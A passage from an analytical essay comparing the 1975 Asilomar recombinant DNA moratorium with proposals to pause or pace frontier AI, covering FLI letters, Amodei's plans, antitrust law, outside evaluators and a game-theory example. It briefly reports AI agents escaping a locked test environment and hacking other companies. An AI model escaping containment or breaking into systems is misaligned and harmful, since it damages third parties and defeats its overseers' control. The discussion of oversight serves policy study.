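Principle 22 does not specify precautions, as the 1975 guidelines did for biologists' experiments, so neither a company nor anyone else can tell whether the company is complying. The principle also covers only systems "designed" to improve themselves. A general-purpose model that writes software might greatly speed up work on its successor, but its developer could plausibly reply that nobody had designed it to improve itself.

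Nobody in 2017 knew what a self-improving AI system would look like, but that only weakly excuses FLI for not specifying safeguards. The organisers of the 1975 conference specified them even though, as Berg (1995) conceded, they had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgement. Selman's slides suggest a better defence, which is that the biologists could borrow containment methods from laboratories that already handled dangerous viruses, while AI researchers had no comparable methods to draw on. AI researchers in 2017 also didn't have to decide on what terms work could restart, because nobody had stopped working.

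FLI's ambitions were also more modest. The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, and they offered the principles as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals", a phrase that reappears in Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). They did well by that standard. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose founders took part, counted more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January, and the total later reached 5,720. The principles are a real example of experts acting before legislators, but they contain very little that a legislator, or a funder like the NIH, could have enforced.

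### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to The Guardian, the signatories wrote that governments should intervene if the leading companies could not agree on a moratorium. Berg's committee had not asked any government to impose its 1974 pause.

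No pause followed, and Tegmark said six months later that he had never expected an immediate one. In an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he cited US Senate hearings as a sign of success. He told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". Berg, by contrast, had postponed his own experiment well before anyone organised a moratorium, and he had no rival company to worry about.

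The letter relied on the first lesson holding true again, and its failure is evidence against the idea that a well-publicised appeal is enough. It does not show that AI developers would refuse every narrower request. The letter asked companies to halt their most ambitious training runs, which were a large part of what they were competing over. The 1974 committee deliberately asked for less, which later writers often forget. For example, Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us*, which compares the recombinant DNA dispute with the control of AI, describes Berg as calling for a worldwide moratorium on "all such experimentation".

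By 2023 Tegmark was also citing government regulation of biology as a model for AI. He told Albergotti that the United States needed an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Albergotti asked whether that would come too late, since a dangerous AI system would already exist by the time anyone tested it. Tegmark replied that this was why biologists have biosafety laboratories and government oversight of risky research. When Albergotti objected that a laboratory leak had killed many people anyway, Tegmark said this called for stronger rules, and that just copying what biologists had done would be a step in the right direction. Much of what he wanted to copy was outside control of the kind the scientists of 1975 had hoped to avoid.

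Rogers, a journalist who had covered the 1975 conference, reached a calmer conclusion in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*. He expected politicians to write the rules for AI, unlike those for genetic engineering, and wondered how many new laws were needed when existing ones already dealt with cybercrime, privacy and racial bias. Because genetic engineering had proved far more complicated than anyone expected, he thought there might be some time to consider the options before any AI apocalypse. This inference is weak, because slow progress in one technology is little evidence about the pace of another. The 2009 panel had been reassured by the pace of AI itself, but Selman reported that within about five years many researchers no longer were.

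### Uses since 2025

FLI went further in September 2025 with a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 106,000 people have signed. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The requirement for public buy-in would have surprised most of the people at Asilomar in 1975. It is much closer to the public say that Science for the People demanded in its open letter.

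In the 1970s, according to Nautilus, the biochemists Erwin Chargaff and Liebe Cavalieri also wanted an outright ban on recombinant DNA for the foreseeable future. Cavalieri even suggested that the Nobel committee announce that it would never give a prize for such work. The 2025 signatories' position is between theirs and Berg's, since the signatories would allow the ban to end but have set no date.

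In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an interviewee defending the statement argued that profit does not make a technology inevitable. Cloning people and improving their DNA could have made somebody a lot of money, yet this has not become a business. Cloning is a better precedent for a lasting ban than the 1974 moratorium, which was temporary from the start. But the restraint on cloning cannot be credited to the 1975 conference, because its agenda left out human genetic engineering. The same is true of restraint in altering the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* treats the call for a moratorium on such work as a separate episode with parallels to 1975.

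The second lesson, that safeguards need not stop progress, is central to the legal debate about international competition. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacked what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief depends on three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

- A lead gained through deregulation will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
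- Regulation slows innovation substantially. He answers that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
- Racing ahead makes a country safer. He expects it to spread tools for information warfare and biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

The history of recombinant DNA gives some support to his second reply, since research went ahead under the new rules, though with the delay that Watson resented. It is little help in judging the other two replies, because the 1975 rules were not tested by an open race between states. Abiri also wants governments to do the regulating rather than leaving it to the experts.

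In April 2026 more than 100 people from universities, government, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat then adopted seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents them as the first statement of an "ongoing Asilomar Process". The principles do not mention 1975, so their only link to the earlier conference is the place and its name. Their subject is weapons, which the 1975 organisers had refused to discuss.

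Some of these principles are firmer than FLI's. Under them, AI systems must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, people must be able to override AI systems, and governments should introduce new nuclear command systems only if these are shown to make nuclear use less likely. Developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. This is recognisably the 1975 idea of matching containment to risk. Berke and colleagues did not name a body to decide whether a system had passed this assessment.

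Tegmark has largely abandoned the idea that experts can regulate AI without legislators. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute published his response to an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He wrote that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal ..." and that lawmakers should put the red lines into law.

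## Whether the model fits commercial AI

Berg himself doubted that the 1975 process could work in a commercial field. In a 2008 article quoted in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), he advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public on regulation as early as possible. Once company scientists dominate the research, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". It was arguably too late for AI by 2017, when the guests at FLI's conference already included people who ran competing AI companies.

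Martin Rees, a British astronomer who works on catastrophic risks, gave Grace similar reasons for doubt. He suspected that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today than in the 1970s, when the field was small and competition and commercial pressure were less intense.

In 2000 Alexander Capron organised an anniversary meeting to ask whether the 1975 conference still had anything to teach. Many of the original organisers came, along with philosophers, historians, ethicists and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the original model no longer suited the field. Powerful commercial forces in genomics had created conflicts of interest that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Opinions on biotechnology had also become too polarised for easy consensus, and the disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that assurances about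 containment did not settle people's commercial and ethical worries. All of these reasons apply to AI at least as well as to genomics.

### Companies that followed the rules anyway

The best counterargument to Berg is the history of his own field. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee, even though the agency's guidelines did not bind companies and many people had expected companies to ignore them. Grace concluded that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

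Elsewhere in the same study she attributes the companies' compliance to social pressure. Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for AI, because social pressure depends on people caring about one another's opinion, while a financial incentive also works on rivals. Companies in the 1970s probably had both reasons to comply. An accident could have brought the lawsuits that Dworkin described, and Cambridge had shown that local fears could lead a city to pass its own laws.

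Following the recombinant DNA rules was also easier for companies than a pause would be for AI companies. Few companies took part in the early discussions, so most faced rules that publicly funded scientists had already written. The rules mostly required better laboratories and weaker bacteria, which a company could buy. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research after Congress had begun to consider a ban.

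Frontier AI companies certainly have the money. They also have some of the incentives:

- **Liability.** In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei is quoted as saying that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees but thinks that liability cannot do the job alone.
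- **Recruitment.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is quite close to the peer pressure of the 1970s, though the evidence is his own account.
- **Reputation.** Alphabet and Microsoft have warned investors that products people consider unethical could damage them, according to Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. But he also cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley which found that showing off a company's seriousness about ethics mattered more than changing its products.

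These incentives could plausibly get a company to pay for testing, monitoring and security, but they are much less likely to make it hold back its main product while a competitor goes ahead.

### Who could call a pause

The closest equivalent in 2026 to Berg's 1974 letter is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. A later version has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement has at least as much prestige behind it as Berg's letter had.

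The signatories, however, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not promise to defer any of their own work, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing these tools before the government gets involved.

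A company can still pause its own work, but nobody in the industry can call a pause that competitors will join. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

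Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to get there in September. By pacing he means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
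2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes an extra year or two would be very valuable now if companies spent it on alignment. The biologists also used their pause to prepare safeguards.

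### The law against agreeing

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination in his second step are "legally challenging". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. A pause could look like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

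Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider that it could face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

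The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because there is no agreement. Companies that join a formal pact with notifications, verification and consequences for leaving run the most. The features that would make a pause hold are therefore also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Berg's committee did not have this problem because its members were deferring experiments, not withholding products from customers.

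Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, not a general exemption from antitrust law, with conditions to stop companies using it as cover for collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are blunter and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring, but he considers this the least likely option in the near term.

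### What exactly would stop

The 1974 committee could name the experiments that worried it. An AI company could instead delay a training run, limit the computing power it uses for research, or wait before using a new model in research, and these measures differ greatly in effect.

Anthropic tried two of them in November 2026. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

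The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effects of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines figures from both.

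| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are very uncertain, and because they come from the same model, they are not independent evidence. They also assume that the wait applies repeatedly as AI improves, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Still, they suggest that a short pause on the right activity can do more than a longer pause on the wrong one. Gould and Bostock point out that neither waiting period would provide the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

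Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström wants the industry to stop, and Lifland also favours a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait as practice.

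### Seeing a breach and punishing it

Biologists in 1974 tended to know one another's plans, and anyone who broke the moratorium would usually have had to publish the result to get credit for it. An AI company can benefit from a model without releasing it, by using it to write code or improve its successor. Outsiders therefore need some way to see what companies are doing internally, which Amodei's first step is meant to provide. He names METR, which evaluates AI models, as a possible inspector and compares the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

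Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government requires supervision and can impose severe penalties. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies' backers paid them competitive salaries, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

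The comparison with Arthur Andersen is a warning about incentives, not evidence that METR has been lenient. But Karpf is right that an evaluator who can only report a breach depends on somebody else to punish it, and AI companies have no funder with the NIH's leverage.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not give them one either. Six companies signed it and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

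The Paypers reported in November 2026, in *New York RAISE Act*, that California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. A company that hides an incident may therefore break the law, but these requirements would not oblige it to join a pause.

### Is there anything like containment?

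The isolated environments in which companies test their models are the closest equivalent to physical containment. OpenAI's agents got out of one in July, so at least that environment was not secure enough. An equivalent to the weakened host is harder to imagine. Biologists lost little by using weakened bacteria, because they needed the bacteria only to copy DNA. An AI company sells its model's abilities, so weakening the model usually weakens the product.

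AI also has no accepted counterpart to the NIH's limit of one survivor in 100 million for weakened hosts. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor. The 1975 organisers also relied on intuition, but they had a procedure for testing a weakened host once somebody had built one.

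### A worked example of a pause

Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be safer if they all slowed down together, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. The following purely illustrative numbers show how good each outcome is for companies A and B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
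| **A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 8 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 3 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both continue and get 3 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had paused.

Verification helps if it is fast. If an evaluator catches A almost immediately and B resumes work, A gets about 3 for cheating instead of 8, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping to the pause. But if A can hide its work until it has an unbeatable lead, the evaluator's report comes too late.

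A legal penalty works even if B cannot respond. Let *p* be the chance that a regulator catches a company that continues, and *F* the fine, so the average penalty for continuing is *pF*. If B pauses, A does better to pause too when 8 − *pF* is less than 6, that is, when *pF* exceeds 2. With a fine of 5, the regulator has to catch more than 40 per cent of violators. The pause can then hold, but to start it, each company still needs to trust that the other will pause. If the regulator catches more than 60 per cent, *pF* exceeds 3 and each company does better to pause whatever the other does.

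Antitrust law, by contrast, discourages companies from agreeing to pause. If an agreement carries an expected legal cost of 4 for each company, the value of pausing together falls from 6 to 2, and both companies prefer to race. A statute that required the pause would remove this cost and could also impose the fine.

The companies may also value the outcomes differently. If they believe that an unchecked race would endanger the winner too, continuing alone might be worth 5 instead of 8. Each would then prefer to pause as long as it knew that the other had paused, and verification might be enough without a fine. This version fits Anthropic's June 2026 statement, quoted by Felstead, that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The other developers have not done so, and the offer remains untested.

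A real pause would involve more than two companies, some of them in China, where an American fine would not apply. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead in AI to Chinese developers if they slow down alone. This is why Amodei includes a third step. Lifland considers it more important than Amodei does, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead.

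The stakes were far lower for a biologist in 1974, who risked a rival publishing first. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its small steps. Investors may value caution, or they may only have expected the delay to cost very little.

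### Who gets to decide

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to the AI industry designing its own regulation. He notes that Amodei took Anthropic public despite his worries. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, raises the related danger of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors.

Blue and Hogan had already made a similar case against FLI's use of the 1975 model. They bring three charges:

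- FLI used the model to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. The biologists discussed laboratory hazards that experts understood, whereas FLI's conference turned attention to speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination.
- It gave the public little chance to take part. FLI published the results, but only invited guests could shape them, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent.
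- It strengthened industry's control. Publicly funded researchers led the 1975 conference, while wealthy people and technology organisations with a financial interest in AI coordinated the 2017 one.

The criticism about industry control is fair for the 2017 conference, but it applies poorly to FLI's later appeals. The 2023 letter still proposed that laboratories and experts write the safety rules, though it also appealed to governments. The 2025 statement and Tegmark's call for legal red lines would take the most important decisions away from companies.

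The charge about the public applies only in part. The 2025 statement's condition of public support gives the public a real veto, but FLI chose the question. The charge about the agenda applies almost fully, because all these appeals concern more powerful future systems. But the danger is harder to call remote now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

Green argues more broadly that technology ethics tends to treat AI as inevitable and to focus on how engineers should build it, rather than whether they should or who should decide. The public has no role in defining the problem, and companies' ethics boards can't veto projects. Developers can therefore adopt ethical language without giving up any authority.

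Amodei's November essay partly fits this description. He asks both whether and how to build AI, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release, the power that Green found ethics boards lacked.

Green thinks the most notable improvements in technology have come from collective action, including by technology workers. The July statement looks like an example, since more than a thousand employees signed it. It was hardly a protest against management, though, because Amodei also signed it and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.
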